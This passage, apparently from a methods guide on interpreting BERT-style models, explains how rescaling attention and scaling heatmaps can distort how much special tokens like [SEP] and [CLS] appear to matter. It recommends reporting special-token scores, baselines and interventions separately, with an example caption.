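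Rescaling attention after hiding special tokens needs more care, because it can make a head that nearly ignores the words appear to attend to them strongly. Yeh and colleagues' tool rescales the remaining attention when users hide special tokens. *Opening the Black Box* (2023), a study of BERT on non-language tasks, did the same to make subtle patterns easier to see. If a head gives [SEP] a share $s$ of its attention, rescaling multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-s)$. For a head that gives [SEP] 98 per cent and two words 1.5 and 0.5 per cent, the factor is 50, and the words now appear to receive 75 and 25 per cent. These new weights are still meaningful, because they are exactly what the head would use if it couldn't attend to [SEP], but they don't show how it actually distributed its attention.

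Heatmaps can also use the same colour scale for all texts. Jacovi and colleagues divided every SHAP score by 0.405, the largest in their data, so a given shade represented the same score in every sentence. But with this method, one extreme score makes all the other texts pale.

Reporting special tokens separately from words avoids most of these problems. In the example, a heatmap could colour the words on their own scale, next to bars for the words' total (0.9), [CLS] (0.5) and [SEP] (2.0). Each special token needs its own bar because scores of 2 and −2 would cancel out in a shared one. If the bias contribution also has a bar, the method doesn't have to divide it among the tokens. Readers can produce either of the versions that hide the special tokens from these numbers, but they can't recover the numbers from a rescaled heatmap. Separate entries are therefore the best default, although they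 don't correct an inflated score.

If the baseline keeps the special tokens, the reader also needs the model's output for that baseline. Suppose the empty text already favours "positive" by 2.5 and the words account for the remaining 0.9. A reader who doesn't see the 2.5 could think that the words explain the whole prediction.

Only an intervention can show that a score is too high. Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random groups of tokens and test whether the summed scores of the remaining tokens predict the effect. If the test included [SEP] as well as the words, it would penalise an inflated [SEP] score, because the predictions would depend mostly on whether [SEP] was present. Replacing [SEP]'s vector with one from another text is safer than removing the token but misses any effect that is the same in every text, so researchers have to say which intervention they used.

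### What to state with the scores

A reader needs the following information to interpret a heatmap:

- the output that the scores explain, such as the difference between two class scores, and its value for this text
- the baseline, the model's output for it, and how the method handles biases
- the score of each special token in this text, and its usual range across the dataset
- the score that corresponds to the darkest shade, and whether the scale is the same for every text
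- for a list of top tokens, whether special tokens could take a place
- any intervention on the special tokens, and the change in output

The caption for the example might read: "The scores add up to 3.4, the difference between positive and negative, with biases divided among the tokens. The words and full stop contribute 0.9, [CLS] 0.5 and [SEP] 2.0. Colours show only the words, and the darkest shade is 0.6. In 500 other reviews, [SEP] scored between 1.9 and 2.1. Replacing the layer 8 vector for [SEP] with one from another review of the same length changed the difference by less than 0.1 in each of 50 trials." A reader could then see that the words supply about a quarter of the total, and that the [SEP] score is probably not evidence about this film.
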